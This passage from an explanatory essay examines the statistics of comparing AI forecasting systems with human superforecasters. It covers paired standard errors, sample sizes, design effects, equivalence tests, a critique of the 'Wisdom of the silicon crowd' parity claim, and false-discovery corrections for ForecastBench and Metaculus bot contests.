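| 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.18 | +0.02 |

The scores run from 0.01 to 0.49, mostly because some outcomes were more surprising than others. The same outcomes surprised both sides, so the differences vary much less. A paired comparison uses only the last column. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to luck, is

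standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. Here s is 0.032 and the standard error is 0.014. An evaluator who treated the two columns as unrelated samples would get 0.128, nine times as much. With a reasonable number of questions, the 95% confidence interval is the mean difference plus or minus about two standard errors.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide written at the AI company Anthropic, recommends pairing two models' scores whenever they answer the same questions, because this adds precision without requiring more questions. If two forecasters' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of questions needed. ForecastBench cannot pair the superforecasters of 2024 with the AI systems of 2026, because they answered different questions.

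### How many questions a test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of independent questions needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which is the test's power. If s is 0.1, for example, detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 takes 7.84 × 100 = 784 questions.

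| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed if s is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 87 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
| 0.005 | 3,136 |

Real contests have far fewer questions. *The copier line* compares the superforecasters with the market price on 57 questions, and its confidence interval implies that s was about 0.065. With that spread, a lead has to reach about 0.017 to be statistically significant, and the superforecasters' lead was 0.0173. If their true lead were 0.01, the result could be significant only if the sample overestimated it by 70% or more. Significant findings from small tests therefore tend to overestimate the true lead.

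The spring 2026 contest between bots and Pros had 99 shared questions, and the head-to-head score varied by about 18 points from question to question. Confirming a true Pro lead of 1.25 points, the margin Metaculus reported, would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years at three seasons a year, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

### When several questions depend on one event

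The formula counts independent questions. If the questions come in groups with related outcomes, each adds less information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of results in each group and ρ is the correlation between score differences within a group. Dividing the total number of results by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results.

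ForecastBench asks each dataset question at up to eight dates. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect at eight dates is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so 784 results give about as much information as 174 independent ones. To match 784 independent results, the evaluator would need 3,528 results, or 441 questions at eight dates each. The extra dates still reduce the number of questions needed, which would be 784 if each were asked at only one date.

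The superforecasters have 521 resolved results on dataset questions, but Karger and colleagues gave them only about 110 such questions, so each question supplies nearly five results on average. With the same ρ, the 521 results carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. Even 180 may be too high, because share prices often fall together and one heatwave can affect many weather stations.

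Miller measured the effect on tests of language models. On a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

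The Iowa election data are a more extreme case, with 951 daily comparisons from just five elections. Erikson and Wlezien calculated that the weekly average of the adjusted polls beat the market price by more than 11 standard errors, which would practically rule out luck if the days were independent. In a footnote, they warned against treating the days as independent. With about 190 days per election, a ρ of only 0.2 gives a design effect of 39 and reduces the 11 standard errors to 1.8, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.8 for five elections. Counting by election is simpler. The polls beat the market in four of the five, and a fair coin would do at least that well 19% of the time.

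An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can resample by event, using these steps:

1. Put all the results that depend on the same event into one group.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as in the original data, allowing the same group to come up more than once.
3. Calculate the mean difference for this new sample.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

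*The copier line* resampled individual questions, which treats two questions about the same election as independent, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. But resampling cannot make up for a lack of events, since five elections can produce only 126 different samples.

The claim that superforecasters beat Polymarket in the 2026 Senate races has the same weakness. Good Judgment scored 16 races, all decided on one day. About four-fifths of the superforecasters' net lead came from Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, where they gave the winning Democrat a higher chance than traders did. One national swing could explain all four results. If ρ was 0.2, the 16 races provide only as much information as four independent races.

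### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

Two forecasters are "statistically indistinguishable" if a test fails to find a difference between them. Tests with fewer questions are more likely to miss a real difference, which makes this description easier to earn.

In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus's interval for the gap between bots and Pros just included zero. Someone could have claimed from this that bots had become statistically indistinguishable from experts, but the bots were clearly behind again the next season.

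To show parity, an evaluator needs an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on the claim that the forecasters are equal. The evaluator first sets a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter. The test must then rule out that the AI is better or worse by at least that margin. At the usual 5% level, the AI passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Small samples usually fail because their intervals are too wide.

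With s at 0.1 and a margin of 0.01, two equally accurate forecasters would need about 860 questions for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test. Proving parity therefore takes about as much data as proving a lead of 0.01.

### Twelve models, 31 questions

In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) made one of the best-known early claims of parity. They took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and attracted 925 human forecasters. They asked 12 language models each question three times, while the outcomes were still unknown, and compared the median answer with the human median from about the same date.

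The models' median forecast scored 0.20 and the human crowd's scored 0.19 (p = 0.850). The abstract calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", and the title says the models "rival human crowd accuracy".

The published figures imply a 95% interval for the models' true score that runs from about 0.07 better than the crowd's to 0.09 worse. Both margins are larger than the crowd's own advantage over always forecasting 50%, which was only 0.06. The test also appears to have been unpaired, because its 60 degrees of freedom match two separate samples of 31. If the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would have reduced the standard error from 0.041 to about 0.030.

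Failing to find a difference does not show equality, so Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test. They set the margin at 0.081, which was half a standard deviation of the scores, a conventional "medium" effect in psychology. The models met this criterion, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.040 for the two one-sided tests.

That margin is far too wide for Brier scores, which vary mainly because some outcomes are more surprising than others. FutureSearch pointed out which other forecasters it would treat as equals:

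| Forecasters | Brier scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The human crowd, and someone who always says 50% | 0.19 and 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Superforecasters' pooled forecast, and that of all participants on Good Judgment Open | 0.146 and 0.195 | 0.049 |
| Someone who knows every answer, and someone who gives 72% to whatever happens | 0 and 0.078 | 0.078 |

The same margin would make the models' improvement over always forecasting 50% too small to matter, yet the paper reports that improvement as a success. A margin below about 0.077 would have reversed the verdict.

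Schoenegger and colleagues disclosed that they had not planned the equivalence test in advance and that its bounds were wide. They used questions that had not yet been resolved, so the answers could not have leaked. The study is decent evidence that a group of 2023 models could beat a constant forecast of 50% (p = 0.026), but it had too few questions to show how the models compared with people.

### The p-values of 2026

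The Forecasting Research Institute reported a one-sided p-value of 0.41 when comparing Cassi AI's system with superforecasters. This means that if the two were equally accurate, the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed amount 41% of the time. The p-value is not the probability that they are equally accurate. The observed gap was about a quarter of a standard error, but the p-value doesn't show the size of that standard error.

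On market questions, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters by 0.005. A rough calculation from the intervals in *The copier line* gives a 95% interval from 0.020 behind to 0.029 ahead. This is consistent with parity, but also with a superforecaster lead almost as large as their overall lead of 0.026 over the best language model in 2024.

The p-values for xAI and Google DeepMind, between 0.14 and 0.16, correspond to gaps of about one standard error, which is weak evidence that these systems were still slightly behind.

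The summer contest between bots and Pros is weaker evidence of parity than the spring contest, despite its p-value of 0.935, because its interval is wider. The high p-value means only that the gap was small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose parity meant a gap of less than 5 points, which is about the difference between giving an outcome 57% and giving it 60%. The 90% interval for spring, about −4.3 to 1.8, falls within that margin, but the interval for summer, about −5.6 to 5.0, does not.

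Averaging the two seasons, weighted by their precision, puts the Pros about 1 point ahead of the bots, with a 95% interval from 4 points ahead to 2 points behind. If the Pros gave 60% to an outcome, the bots would typically have given it between 57.5% and 61%. This is the best available evidence that the top bots, as a team, are close to the Pros, although nobody had decided beforehand how small a gap would count as parity.

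The same caution applies to claims that humans lead. Wilson headlined the summer results "Pros Beat Bots" but explained that the sample was too small to confirm that the Pros were really ahead. The Pros have won all six seasons, which would happen 1 time in 64 if each season were a coin toss. But their clear wins were against older bots, so the streak is weak evidence about how they compare with the bots of 2026.

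### Picking winners from 527 entries

Testing many forecasters produces some winners by luck. *The copier line* tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price, and 437 were significantly worse before any correction. If the other 90 were all exactly as accurate as the price, about two of them would look significantly better by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that did.

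A false-discovery correction allows for this by limiting the expected share of false findings among those accepted. In the common Benjamini–Hochberg version, the evaluator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests, and divides it by its rank. Schoenegger and colleagues applied it to the p-values for their three main hypotheses:

| Rank | Original p-value | Calculation | Corrected p-value |
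|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 × 3 / 1 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.026 × 3 / 2 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.850 × 3 / 3 | 0.850 |

A p-value of 0.026 remains significant after correction for three tests. With 527 tests, even Cassi's p-value of 0.004 is adjusted to 0.004 × 527 / 1, or about 2.1, which is capped at 1.

The result depends on which tests the evaluator corrects together. *The copier line* corrected wins and losses separately. With a single correction for both, the hundreds of clear losers would have pushed Cassi's system and the superforecasters to about rank 440, where both would probably have passed. But if 5% of those roughly 440 findings were false, that would be 22 false findings, and both wins could be among them. Separate corrections are therefore right for deciding whether any entry beats the market.

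The number of resamples also matters. With the post's 2,000 resamples, the smallest possible p-value was 0.0005, so a single outstanding system could not have survived the correction. This limit did not change the result for Cassi, whose p-value was higher, but a test with hundreds of entrants needs many more resamples.

In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the human crowd's 0.19. But GPT-4 was the best of 12 models, and the difference was not significant after a correction for all the comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes software that can make such corrections routine. It corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

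Naming one system before seeing its results avoids the problem, because a single test leaves no chance to pick a lucky winner. To avoid the problem, a test of Cassi's system would use only forecasts it made after the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out on 16 July.

Before the first question opens, an evaluator should publish the list of entrants, the main comparison, the margin for parity and the number of independent events needed. The evaluator should correct comparisons involving any other entrants for the number of tests. Afterwards, the evaluator should report the mean difference with a confidence interval calculated by resampling events. The AI is better if the whole interval favours it, and equal for practical purposes if the interval lies inside the margin. If the interval includes zero and extends beyond the margin, the evaluator should report the result as inconclusive.
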